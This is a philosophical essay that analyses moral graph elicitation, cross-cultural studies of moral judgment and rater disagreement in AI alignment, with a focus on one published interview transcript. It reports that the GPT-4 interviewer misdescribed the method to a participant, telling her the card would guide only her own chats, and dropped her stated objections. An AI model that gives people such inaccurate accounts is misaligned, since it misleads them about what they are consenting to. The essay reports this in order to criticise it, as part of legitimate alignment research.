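Fraser and Hauser prefer an example from Chiapas in Mexico. Rural Mayan people there judged harmful acts no worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, while urban Mayan people nearby and Western internet users judged the acts substantially worse. This looks more like a disagreement about a moral rule. But some philosophers count a lack of systematic reflection as a shortcoming, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about the American case. None of these studies shows what people would think after a great deal of such reflection.

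### The same stories in ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tried to compare moral judgments more systematically by presenting the same short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles, and the rural European community of Storozhnitsa. In each story, someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate, some described it as an accident, and some gave the person a motive for or against it. Participants rated how bad the act was, what punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

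Overall, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of being judged one point more harshly on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft but only 1.5 for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and made no significant overall difference among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In each of a second set of stories, one man hit another for a different reason. Nearly every society excused him if he was defending himself or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. If he hit someone because he mistook a playful scuffle for a real fight, people in Los Angeles largely excused him and people on Yasawa did not.

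Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that no society simply ignores intentions, although these results seem to show that societies apply different standards to the same act. The original study's statistical model estimated a variance of 0.26 for differences in how much weight societies gave intent overall, and 0.64 for differences in how they judged particular scenarios. Much of the disagreement was therefore about particular kinds of wrong.

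Barrett and Saxe suggest one reason is that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything at all in a shared supply, so believing that the substance was harmless is no excuse. Americans take a similar view of speeding, where not knowing the limit isn't much of an excuse. If this is right, people in different societies could share a principle about carelessness and apply it in different circumstances, as sorting by context assumes. However, the experiment didn't test this explanation.

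People given the same words may not have judged the same situation either. In a 2016 blog post for Cognition and Culture, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber points out that the story about the bag involves strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Yasawans also gave much the same mild rating to every act, perhaps because they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the right way to answer. Barrett replied that "some, much, or all" of the variation could come from people interpreting the stories differently, but that it could equally come from real differences of opinion about the same act. So the largest experiment of this kind can't show how much of the disagreement was about circumstances.

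In one story, a man hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that toughening him up was praiseworthy. No society treated this belief as an excuse, and Barrett and colleagues take this as a hint that people nearly everywhere are at least weak moral objectivists. But the man's belief contradicted the prevailing view in his community, and participants might have been more lenient if his whole community had agreed with him.

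*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people condemned wrongs less severely when they happened far away or long ago, or when local authorities approved of them. People's moral judgments do depend on context. But distance is a poor reason to think an act less wrong, so a method that records the contexts people respond to could also record their indifference to strangers.

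### Why people who rate AI answers disagree

Developers can also find evidence among the people they pay to compare AI answers, who often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets. Some arose because the request was ambiguous and each answer fitted a different reading of it. Others concerned length, layout, how much expertise an answer assumed, or the way a model refused. Disagreements over ambiguous requests and assumed expertise come largely from missing context. If the raters knew that the user was a nurse, for example, they could more easily agree on how technical the answer should be. A preference for lists over paragraphs is mostly taste. Disagreements about refusals are the most likely to involve a clash of values, though two raters may also imagine different users behind the same request.

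*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that unstated assumptions about context may be an overlooked source of disagreement among people who label data. Labellers usually get very little context. When researchers told them the probable race or dialect of a post's author, their judgments about hate speech changed, and people assessing translations agreed more when they had detailed instructions. In other research the paper cites, over half of labellers wanted more context. But extra context can also cause disagreement, because two labellers who learn an author's race may disagree about whether it should affect their judgment.

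In a larger exercise, *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) asked 612 people directly about 683 values, rights and duties, each in connection with one of 100 situations. People agreed with the value, right or duty 81% of the time, and 30% of the time they said that a perspective was missing. The other 19% may not all be disagreement about values, because although everyone judging a situation had the same description, the descriptions left room for people to picture different events. The measure can also miss disagreement, because it would count people as agreeing if they all said that honesty and loyalty matter in a situation, even if they ranked the two in opposite orders.

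Nobody appears to have measured how much of raters' disagreement comes from missing context and how much from values. Ratings alone couldn't show this, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who installs solar panels, which might be to help the environment or to save money. They used a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality, in which 876 of the 1,376 participants explained at least one of their choices. Dealing with conflicts between the choices and the explanations improved the researchers' estimates of what participants valued. Separating context from values would require raters to explain their ratings in a similar way, then rate the same answers again with more context.

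### What the votes on the moral graph can show

MGE does ask people for their reasons, so its data might be more informative. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71 comparisons between values received enough votes to consider, and that the organisers dropped only 2 of them (just under 3%) because participants disagreed about which value was wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues later put omissions at about 4%, but their paper's graph has 100 arrows, so the two counts must differ in some way. Both rates are strikingly low for a trial that asked people about abortion.

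But participants voted on only 71 of the 3,570 possible pairs of the graph's 85 values, or 2%. Many of the other pairs would have been pointless to compare because the values have little in common. However, a language model chose the pairs by looking for values where one could be a wiser version of the other, so it would seldom choose two values from opposed outlooks.

The software also showed people stories close to their own concerns. The participant who called abortion murder ended up with the card "Religious Adherence". The winning value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Most of the people who compared these two cards probably had religious concerns themselves. We can't tell from their agreement how they would have voted between the winner and "Informed Autonomy",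 the value most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion.

The stories made agreement more likely. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages the answer they were looking for. A parent who believes in discipline can agree that the narrator who discovered curiosity became wiser and still think that most ten-year-olds need a routine. GPT-4 had supplied circumstances in which curiosity works, so participants weren't voting on how often it does.

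Suppose 90% of participants approved of the move from discipline to curiosity, and then judged an equally persuasive story about the reverse move. If only 10% approved of the reverse, the participants would mostly be judging the values. If 70% approved, at least 60% must have approved of both moves, and their votes would be little evidence of which value is wiser.

Disagreement about direction is also only one kind of disagreement. The organisers also dropped comparisons with widely scattered answers, as measured by entropy:

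H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of voters who gave answer i. H is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 2 if the votes split evenly among the four possible answers. With 500 participants and three stories each, the 71 comparisons averaged at most about 21 votes each. A comparison with 20 votes might have 9 for "wiser", 1 for "less wise", 5 for "unrelated" and 5 for "not sure". Only one person disputes the direction, so the comparison would not count as contested. But H would be 1.73, close to the maximum, and fewer than half of the voters would have seen a gain in wisdom.

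The institute doesn't report how many comparisons it removed for scattered answers. That number is important because someone who thinks that discipline and curiosity both matter, and that neither replaces the other, would probably answer "unrelated". Participants therefore failed to agree on at least 2 comparisons, the ones dropped for disputed direction.

Participants could still say that a narrator had become less wise, but on most comparisons few did. This is some evidence that people with different politics can recognise the same improvements when they read about them. But it doesn't show that their original disagreements were about circumstances, because a single ranking of values for every context would produce just as little conflict. Sorting values by context helps only where their ranking differs between contexts. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how many values changed rank,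 but the institute released the data, so someone could count them.

### Values that carry over to other scenarios

Another result from the trial seems to count against the idea that values are highly contextual. Participants saw cards from the scenario they had chosen and from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply in their own. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations, which they want because a model will be used in many situations that no participant considered. But they also argue that averaging fails because values are highly contextual. If a value proposed for a question about the January 6 rioters works equally well in the scenario about a pregnant girl, it is hard to see what averaging across the two would lose.

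Klingefjord and colleagues can answer that different scenarios may share a context. A parent asking about homework and a girl asking about abortion may both be in distress, and a value suited to people in distress would apply to both. So a value could depend heavily on context and still carry over between scenarios. This is a good answer, but it means the comparison doesn't test whether values depend on context.

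The way the software chose the cards weakens the result further. It started with 12 cards that had received a high share of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. Participants therefore usually saw a card from another scenario only if it resembled their own value. Someone who wanted to comfort the girl would seldom have seen a card about describing weapons accurately. Cards chosen for their similarity did about equally well wherever they came from, but the near-identical percentages don't show how a random card would have done. They are therefore weak evidence both that values generalise and that they aren't contextual.

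A better experiment would show people randomly chosen cards and vary the context within a single scenario. If participants approved of the same cards whether the girl was panicking or calmly weighing her options, the claim that values are highly contextual would be hard to defend.

### Fixing the situation

To find out how much disagreement comes from circumstances, researchers could describe one situation in full and see who still disagrees. Participants would first advise the girl from her one-line request alone. Then they would all learn the same facts about her, for example that she is 19 and eight weeks pregnant, that her parents will support either decision, and that her church opposes abortion. They would describe the case in their own words, so researchers could check that everyone understood it the same way, and then advise her again. Finally, they would read the best evidence on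 any factual question that still divided them, such as the effects of abortion on health, and advise her a third time.

Suppose 100 pairs of participants gave opposing advice at the start. If 60 of them agreed once they had the same girl in mind, different pictures of her circumstances would account for 60% of the original disagreement. If another 15 agreed after reading the evidence, different factual beliefs would account for 15%, and 25 pairs would still disagree. The researchers would also have to count the pairs that began to disagree along the way, since some pairs will have agreed at first only because they were imagining different girls.

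The 25 remaining disagreements would not all be radical, since some of those people might change their minds after more reflection. Researchers also can't settle every belief for participants. They can tell everyone how old the girl is, but not whether the fetus has a soul. But they could ask participants to suppose first that it has one, and then that it doesn't. If the participant who called abortion murder would call it murder in both cases, that participant's disagreement with the others did not come from different beliefs about souls.

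## Is the disagreement settled, set aside or lost?

Klingefjord and colleagues published the whole interview with the participant who called abortion murder, so readers can see what happened to that claim. She was a hard case for the method because a language model had rated her opening answer the most ideological of all the responses to the abortion request.

### How a claim about everyone became a card about the user

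The participant began by addressing the girl: "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." Her reasons were that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. These are claims about God, the fetus and the act, so whether they are true doesn't depend on who the girl is or what she believes.

In the first reply, the interviewer restated the participant's claims as facts about her, saying that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings, and asked about a decision she had made on that basis. She instead repeated her point, writing that God forbids killing, that people in ancient times had ways to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the commandment. The interviewer answered that her faith strongly influenced her decisions and asked again for an example. Neither mentioned killing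 after that.

In her example, she was in college and thought she was pregnant. She was more concerned about herself then, and would have had an abortion. Since then she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. MGE is meant to capture this kind of change. But the interviewer concluded that she valued maturing and reflecting, and left out the lesson she thought she had learned, that abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues treat having considered an abortion as a sign of expertise, so by their measure she was probably one of the experts.

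The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", begins "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." The list below it covers feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, the consequences of not keeping to them, and situations where they guide the user's decisions. The card doesn't mention the fetus, killing or Christianity.

The participant noticed at once that Christianity was missing. She accepted the card "As long as the person is a Christian", because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the card was specific to her, and that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs according to their own values. She refused again, saying that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god and that doing so would be a lie. The interviewer then asked whether the card reflected what she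 wanted, considering only her own interactions with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value.

The transcript shows no change to the card after this. Her claim about abortion had dropped out at the interviewer's first reply, and her claim about other religions dropped out when the interviewer narrowed the question to her own chats. The card's wording covers Muslim users as well as Christian ones, so a model that followed it would do for a Muslim user exactly what she had refused to endorse.

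A context such as "When advising a Christian" would have kept her condition but lost part of her view. She also thought that a chatbot should not encourage other faiths anywhere, and if her card didn't apply to Muslim users, other participants' values would determine how the model treated those users.

The interviewer also misdescribed the method as one in which her values would guide only her own chats. That is user customization, whereas MGE uses everyone's cards to guide one model. So she gave her final, qualified yes to something MGE does not offer. A single transcript can't show how often this happened, but Klingefjord and colleagues present this one as a success in which the process got past an ideological statement to what the participant really attends to.

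Klingefjord and colleagues' test for ideology helps explain why they see it that way. Under the prompt used to rate the opening answers, a response was ideological if it echoed slogans, tried to persuade the reader, or included "strong normative judgments about the lives of others". The last criterion would also cover someone who said that slavery is wrong. A person repeating a party line and a person with a considered conviction about how everyone should act would both score highly, though only the first took the view from somebody else. The scores were used only for analysis, but Klingefjord and colleagues describe the participant's card as a substantial reduction in ideology, while from her side it left out part of what she had said.

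A later account of the trial by Edelman and colleagues makes the process sound smoother. They write that people who wanted a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out, on reflection, to care about the girl finding trusted mentors and connecting her choice to her faith and conscience. Other interviews may have gone that way, but in the published one the participant mentions neither mentors nor conscience, and she names the Bible as what helps her decide.

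### The objection that relativism loses disagreement

The philosopher G. E. Moore raised a similar problem in 1912 against simple subjectivism, the view that someone who calls an act wrong is only reporting their own attitude to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with Jane, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who says that it is permitted. If subjectivism is correct, Jane is saying that she disapproves of eating meat, and Eric is saying that he doesn't. Both statements can be true, so they do not contradict each other. But Jane and Eric obviously disagree, so subjectivism must misdescribe what they are saying.

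The same objection applies to relativism about communities. *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement* (van Gorkum, 2020) retells an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a missionary visits an island whose people happily practise cannibalism. The islanders call killing outsiders for their scalps good, and the missionary calls it bad. If each side only meant that the practice fits, or doesn't fit, the standards of its own community, both would be right. They would be talking past each other, like two people arguing about a "bank" when one means a financial institution and the other the side of a river. *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Sodoma, 2021) calls this the "problem of lost disagreement".

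MGE is a procedure, not a theory of what moral words mean, so Moore's argument can't refute it. But the interviewer replaced the participant's words "an abortion would be murder" with something close to "I value life as sacred", which is the kind of substitution Moore accused subjectivists of making. The new statement contradicts nothing that another participant could say about their own values. An organiser who read only the cards would find little sign that the participants disagreed about abortion, even if they disagreed completely.

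*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes conflicting preferences from moral disagreement. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. They don't disagree about any fact, so the right response is a fair compromise. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they ought to give their vacation money to charity. Both would like to go on vacation, but only if it is morally permissible. Their preferences are identical, so a survey of what they want would miss their disagreement about what they owe to people in need. The participant's change of mind was also about morality. In college she would have chosen an abortion, and she now thinks that choosing it would have been wrong. The interviewer treated her disagreement with other participants as a conflict of preferences, like Carla's with Dan, when it was a moral disagreement, like Emma's with Fred.

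### Three replies, tried on the transcript

Relativists have several answers to Moore and Hare. If one of these answers works, a defender of MGE could say that the participant still disagrees with others even though the cards are compatible.

One reply is that moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes. Jane wants people to stop eating meat and Eric doesn't, so they can't both get what they want, even if what they each say is true. Van Gorkum suggests that people can communicate such attitudes without literally stating them, so a missionary who calls cannibalism bad is also taking a stand against it. This fits the transcript well, since the participant wants no chatbot to encourage anyone in a false religion, while a Muslim participant would presumably want one that helps Muslims keep to Islam, and one model can't do both.

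But then the interviewer was wrong to treat the conflict as over. It asked the participant only about her own chats, where the attitudes no longer clashed, and recorded her answer. The card omits the attitude that did clash, which was about what a chatbot should say to other people. This reply also leaves out something she cared about. She said that other people's religion was false, which implies that somebody is mistaken. Two people can want conflicting things without either being mistaken, so she was doing more than wanting others to believe something else.

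Another reply comes from assessor relativists, who hold the truth relativism of the polygamy example. They accept that the two sides contradict each other but deny that either has to be at fault, because Jane's judgment is true by her standards and Eric's is true by his. The philosopher Crispin Wright gives a simple argument that one of them must be mistaken. If eating meat is wrong, Eric believes something false, and if it isn't, Jane does. Assessor relativists answer that this argument depends on a single set of standards, and that Jane and Eric have different ones.

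This reply keeps the disagreement but does not support what the interviewer said. The interviewer offered respect for everyone's beliefs, as if there were a position from which the participant and a Muslim were both right about their faiths. Assessor relativism provides no such position. By the participant's standards, the Muslim is wrong and a chatbot that encourages him is spreading a lie. A developer might have good reasons to make the chatbot help him anyway, but would be overruling her standards by applying another.

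Faultless disagreement would also undermine the rest of MGE. Sodoma objects that if disagreements between communities never involve a mistake, they give nobody a reason to think again. In her examples, if you calculate that each person's share of a restaurant bill is $43 and your friend gets $45, you should check your sums, but if your friend likes licorice and you don't, there is nothing to check. MGE's arrows only make sense if moral values are at least a little like the bill, because participants are supposed to recognise that one value corrects an error or omission in another. So a defender of MGE can't say both that clashing values are faultless and that people should learn from the clash.

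Sodoma prefers a third reply, which relies on what the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose two people who share an office both know that it is 18 degrees but argue about whether the room is cold. They are arguing about what should count as cold in their office, which decides whether they turn on the heating. Similarly, a person who says that eating animals is wrong and a person who denies it may each be speaking truly by their own standard while pressing the other to adopt it. Sodoma argues that one standard can work better as a morality than another, so such a dispute can expose a mistake, though it doesn't have to.

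This best describes the last part of the interview. The participant and the interviewer had moved from arguing about abortion to arguing about which standard should govern what ChatGPT tells people of other faiths. She wanted the standard of her own religion, and the interviewer wanted each user's own values to decide. The argument had a practical point because everyone would share one model. However, the interviewer never presented its side as a position that she could dispute. It said that the process was not about promoting one set of beliefs over another, and then it changed the question. The card did not record that she had refused the interviewer's standard.

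Sodoma's account has a limit here too. Most people who call abortion murder would deny that they are negotiating over a word. Sodoma can answer that speakers are often wrong about how their language works, and that arguments over a word can matter a great deal, as when people dispute whether "torture" includes waterboarding. But the participant also said that the fetus has a soul and that Jesus is the only way to God, and these are claims about what exists, not about morality. A thorough moral relativist can still think they are simply true or false. The interviewer treated them as personal values along with everything else, so it relativised more than any moral relativist needs to.

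### Agreeing on a reply without agreeing about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues report agreement about ChatGPT's reply. They do not claim that participants came to agree about abortion. But they also write that they found "value convergence for contentious topics like abortion" across the political spectrum, which a reader could easily take to mean that people who disagreed about abortion now disagree less.

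People can agree on the moral question and disagree about how the chatbot should reply, or the reverse. Two people who both think abortion is murder may disagree about the reply, because one wants the chatbot to say so and the other thinks a machine should not preach to a frightened girl. Two people who disagree about abortion may both want the chatbot to ask the girl whom she trusts. So even if people agreed completely on the reply, we would learn very little about how much they disagree on the moral question.

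They can't always be kept apart, though. Suppose a chatbot follows "Faith-anchored personal growth", the winning value in the religious part of the graph, and the girl thinks it over, decides to have the abortion and asks for the address of a clinic. Someone who sees abortion as murder will think the chatbot should not help, and someone who sees it as her right will think it should. The earlier agreement on the winning value doesn't settle which of them is right, and the chatbot still has to give her the address or withhold it.

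The best defence of MGE is that people can agree on what to do without settling the moral question. A chatbot has to answer the girl now and can't wait for the argument about abortion to end. People often cooperate this way. A nurse who opposes abortion and a nurse who supports it can follow the same guidance on how to talk to a distressed patient without changing their minds or pretending that the other is right. If a large group of Americans can agree on how a chatbot should talk to the girl, that is a real achievement, even though they still disagree about abortion.

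Robinson's account of moral disagreement supports a modest version of this defence. For Robinson, looking for principles that people already share is preliminary work. It can dissolve some of the disagreement, but a designer then needs another method for the rest, such as a fair compromise or treating people's judgments as evidence about which answer is correct. Used this way, MGE would be a reasonable first step.

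But a practical settlement is one that people knowingly accept. The two nurses know that they disagree and know what the guidance says. The participant in the transcript had been told that her card would apply to her own chats, so her answer can't count as consent to a rule for everybody. The interviewer could have told her that one chatbot has to answer people of every religion, that other participants want it to support Muslims in their faith, and that the rule under discussion would help each user keep to their own beliefs, and then asked whether she could live with that. She might have said yes for the sake of peace, or because the same rule protects Christians in places where they are a minority. If she had said no, the organisers would have had a recorded objection to deal with.

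The defence also depends on the process being legitimate. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), a research group's summary of an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, reports their argument that where reasonable people disagree, none of crowdsourcing, human feedback or constitutional AI gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. MGE participants rated the process highly, but at least one misunderstood where her card would apply.

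The question of abortion itself was set aside, and there is nothing wrong with that as long as everyone knows it happened. The participant's objection to supporting other religions was lost, because no one can tell from the card and the graph alone that she made it.

### Conflicts that the graph leaves out

When MGE can't reconcile a conflict, it omits the comparison and leaves the choice to the model. The 4% that Klingefjord and colleagues report omitting counts conflicts between finished cards, so it presumably excludes the participant's dispute with the interviewer, which disappeared during the interview, before any vote took place.

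Leaving the choice to the model also means that public input has the least influence on the questions that divide the public most. When the girl writes to the model, its earlier training will largely determine how it responds.

Klingefjord and colleagues also found one small cycle (a loop of arrows) in the trial and ignored it when they calculated the ranking. Ignoring a cycle can turn a near tie into a clear win, so it may not be a neutral way to handle a tie.

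Suppose that in one context there are three values: reminding the girl of her church's teaching, helping her reach her own decision, and giving her a list of viewpoints. The religious participants mostly see a story about someone who moves from the second value to the first, and they call it a gain in wisdom. The secular participants mostly see the reverse story and say the same about that. Both stories win a majority of those who read them, so the two arrows form a loop. Participants also judge that helping her decide is wiser than giving her a list. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, PageRank gives these scores:

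| Treatment of the loop | Church's teaching | Her own decision | List of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both arrows | 0.464 | 0.486 | 0.050 |
| Ignore both arrows | 0.260 | 0.481 | 0.260 |

With the loop, the two main values score almost the same, which fairly reflects a divided public. Without it, helping her decide scores nearly twice as high as the church's teaching, which drops to the same score as a list that nobody preferred to anything. The remaining lead comes entirely from the comparison with the list, which gives no evidence of how the two main values compare with each other.

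A model trained to follow the highest-ranked value would always help the girl reach her own decision here and never use its discretion. To leave the choice open, the software would have to detect that participants had not ranked the top value above its main rival, and the paper describes no such check. The trial's single small cycle probably did little harm, but a larger trial that deliberately compared opposed values would probably produce more cycles.

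Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two fallbacks for cycles: separate personalised models or a vote. Neither would have satisfied the participant in the transcript. Separate models would give her a chatbot that agreed with her and give Muslims one that supported Islam, and she had already rejected a very similar offer from the interviewer. She might well lose a vote. But a vote has a clear advantage over leaving the comparison out, because it produces a count. If 60% of people want a chatbot to support users of every faith and 40% don't, the losers know they lost, and everyone can see how many people disagreed.

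### Telling the user about the disagreement

Some researchers would prefer the model to state the disagreement. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* argues that training a model to converge on a single answer risks favouring some perspectives and excluding others, and recommends presenting a range of reasonable responses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, asks developers to be explicit about the trade-offs that arise when people's preferences conflict. It also identifies an opportunity for "group-conditioned" Overton pluralism, presumably covering the range of views within a particular group. That would suit the girl, because she says she is a Christian and Christians disagree about abortion. The chatbot could explain where they disagree and why, without guessing which kind of Christian she is.

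The Pluralistic Repair Score of Vishwarupe and colleagues measures whether disagreement stays visible when the user pushes back. Each time a user insists on a contested claim without giving a new reason, annotators score the model's reply as

S × G × R

S is 1 if the reply marks the view it expresses as partial, and 0 if it doesn't. G is 1 if the reply openly names a conflicting view or conflicting evidence, and a vague phrase like "it depends" doesn't count. R is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 for a mixture, and 0 if it simply gives in. The three numbers are multiplied, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them scores 0. The final score is the average over all such replies.

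The MGE interviewer's reply to the participant's second refusal would probably score zero. She had insisted on her view, and the interviewer neither gave in nor argued. It said that the process was about understanding each person's values, and never mentioned that other participants wanted the opposite. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed the score for advice rather than interviews, and an interviewer has good reason not to argue with a participant. But it could have mentioned the conflict without arguing about it, and she needed to know about the conflict to judge what she was agreeing to.

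Ordinary chatbots do not reliably state disagreement either. In a small test by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the now outdated Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly named the tension only about 30% of the time, so developers may have to train models to do this.

Openness has its own difficulties. A girl in distress may not want a survey of Christian opinion. Somebody must also decide which views are reasonable enough to include. The participant would not be content to see "abortion is murder" presented as one reasonable view among several, and many developers would hesitate to include her belief that other religions are false. People also disagree about what counts as a good reason. Annotators using the repair score at first disagreed so often about whether a model had changed its position on principle or given in that Vishwarupe and colleagues had to tighten the rules to make the ratings consistent enough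 to use. They suggest reporting how the scores vary when raters have other ideas of a good reason.

These difficulties mostly concern what to tell the user and when, and are much less of a problem for the records that organisers keep. A model could follow the winning value while it comforts the girl, and mention the dispute only if she asks whether abortion is wrong. It could then tell her that people who agreed on how it should talk to her disagree about the answer, and give their reasons. The cards alone don't contain enough information for this, because the interviews were designed to get past such claims. But Klingefjord and colleagues say that each winning value can be traced back to what individual participants wrote. The organisers could therefore attach the original claims to the cards, including the condition that this participant put on hers.

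## Does the method assume that more than one morality can be correct?

What the method assumes depends on its steps, not on a sentence GPT-4 wrote as the interviewer in one conversation. It told the Christian participant that each person's "beliefs and values are respected", and she might well have taken this for relativism, since supporting every user's religion can seem to imply that no religion is mistaken. To find out what the method assumes, we can ask of each step the least a person must believe to accept it. If any step requires pluralist metaethics, the view that more than one moral standard can be correct, then nobody who believes in a single true morality could consistently accept the method.

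| Step in MGE | The least one must believe | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Assign two values to different contexts | The right response varies with the circumstances | Almost nobody |
| Count only personal, non-instrumental criteria of choice as values | These criteria include enough of what matters to guide a chatbot | People whose morality consists mainly of rules |
| Look for a value behind a rule or doctrine | The rule serves some good that makes sense without it | People who think the rule binds whatever good it does |
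| Call one value wiser without a final standard | People can recognise an improvement without knowing what would be best | People who think every moral comparison must follow from a first principle |
| Draw an arrow when most voters agree | Agreement is evidence of wisdom, or a fair way to decide | People who trust scripture, conscience or expertise over a vote |

The method does not assume that more than one morality can be correct, because none of the beliefs in the middle column implies this. Several of them do exclude people, but mostly for reasons unrelated to relativism.

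### Contexts need only situation-dependence

Suppose a girl is considering an abortion, and the graph assigns comfort to "When the user is in distress" and careful reasoning to "When the user has a decision to make". A utilitarian can accept this because comfort relieves the girl while she is panicking, and careful reasoning helps her choose better once she is calm. A Kantian can accept it because respecting her ability to decide for herself includes helping her become calm enough to use it. A priest who believes that abortion is always wrong can accept it too, since he may comfort a crying girl before he mentions the commandment. All three believe in one correct morality, and each could explain the switch from comfort to reasoning by a principle that applies to everybody.

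Contexts that mention a user's beliefs, such as "When advising a Christian", don't have to imply relativism, though they look more like it. A cook can suggest lentils to a vegetarian without thinking that eating meat is wrong for vegetarians and fine for everyone else. The cook may think vegetarians are mistaken and still want them to have a dinner they will eat. The participant in the transcript refused the equivalent for Muslims because she thought encouraging a false religion would be a lie. She objected to that kind of help, and would have done so even if every organiser had believed in one true morality.

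The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds one of the strongest views of how much morality depends on circumstances. His view, moral particularism, is that correct moral judgments do not rest on general principles. A fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back, but if I then learn that you stole it from the library, it may be no reason at all. Someone who believes in principles would add an exception for theft, but Dancy doubts that morality depends on completing the list of exceptions.

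Dancy is still not a relativist, because he thinks particular cases have right answers that do not depend on who is judging. His view also reveals a gap in Harman's test, which is whether some further demand on two people explains why they should act differently. A particularist may have no such general demand to offer, yet believe that anyone in exactly the girl's position should do what she should.

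Particularism suits MGE less well than one might expect. A moral graph stores general claims of the form "in context *c*, this value is wiser than that one", and a model has to apply them to conversations that no participant saw. A particularist would expect some of these claims to fail. For example, comfort may usually be best for a distressed user, but not if the user is distressed because a friend has stopped breathing.

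### Wong's two correct moralities

David Wong's pluralistic relativism does hold that more than one morality can be correct. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong describes growing up Chinese American in the Midwest with a mother who did not understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought people had to earn contentment by fulfilling their responsibilities, above all to their families. Half of him agreed with her, and the other half wanted to be free to pursue happiness.

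Wong gives another example from the 1986 film *A Great Wall*. A girl in China learns about privacy from her Chinese American cousin, and objects when her mother opens her letters. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life. They can both value privacy and family closeness and disagree only about which comes first. Wong defines metaethical relativism as the thesis that there is no single true or most justified morality. This is compatible with his own view that many moralities are ruled out.

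On Dancy's view, one mother can be right to open a letter and another wrong only if the two cases differ in some way. On Wong's view, a morality centred on relationships can permit a mother to open a letter while a morality centred on rights forbids the same act, without either morality being mistaken.

If people from both traditions took part in MGE, one group might call the move from privacy to family closeness a gain in wisdom, and the other might say the same of the reverse. The arrows would then form a loop. Klingefjord and colleagues expect loops in struggles for power and otherwise hope for a balancing value. But two sound moralities that rank the same goods differently could produce a loop without a power struggle. Klingefjord and colleagues are therefore more optimistic than Wong about finding one answer.

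A pluralist could still use the method as it is, and so could an objectivist. If trials in Nigeria and the United States produced different graphs, Wong could regard both as records of correct moralities. An objectivist could instead conclude that the two countries' circumstances differ, or that people in at least one of them have something to learn.

### Values behind rules

Klingefjord and colleagues take their basic definition of values from Charles Taylor's essay "What Is Human Agency?", which treats them as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, a version of this essay is the only text Taylor devoted entirely to "strong evaluation", one of his central ideas. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, a 1989 working paper, Taylor illustrates the idea with a strawberry ice cream. If he stops wanting one after lunch, it no longer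 has any claim on him. But someone who stopped caring about a strongly evaluated goal would be shown to be "insensitive or brutish or morally perverse".

A value in this sense is more than a taste, because the person who holds it thinks that lacking it would be a failing. This definition fits well with moral objectivism. It also makes the interviewer's phrase "your personal values" misleading, since people rarely think their deepest values matter only because they hold them.

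MGE narrows the definition by recording what people attend to in their own choices. This is a reasonable way to describe a good adviser, whose skill lies largely in what she notices, but it works less well for rules. A person who would never lie to a patient may rule out lying before she starts weighing her options. The theories of choice that Klingefjord and colleagues draw on allow for criteria that exclude options, but the cards they published list things to look for, and a prohibition doesn't fit naturally into such a list.

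Accepting the interviewer's question about what good a rule protects requires a stronger belief. A utilitarian would welcome the question, because utilitarians usually see moral rules as tools for producing good results. A Kantian would object that the rule against making a promise you intend to break doesn't depend on its results. The participant in the transcript quoted "Thou shalt not kill" as God's command. She could probably have named some benefits of obeying it, but she would presumably think it binding without them.

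The step therefore assumes that moral rules serve goods that we can describe without mentioning the rules. This is a claim about the structure of morality, and a person can accept it while believing that only one morality is correct. A strict utilitarian who rejects relativism could have designed an interview that left out the participant's claim about killing.

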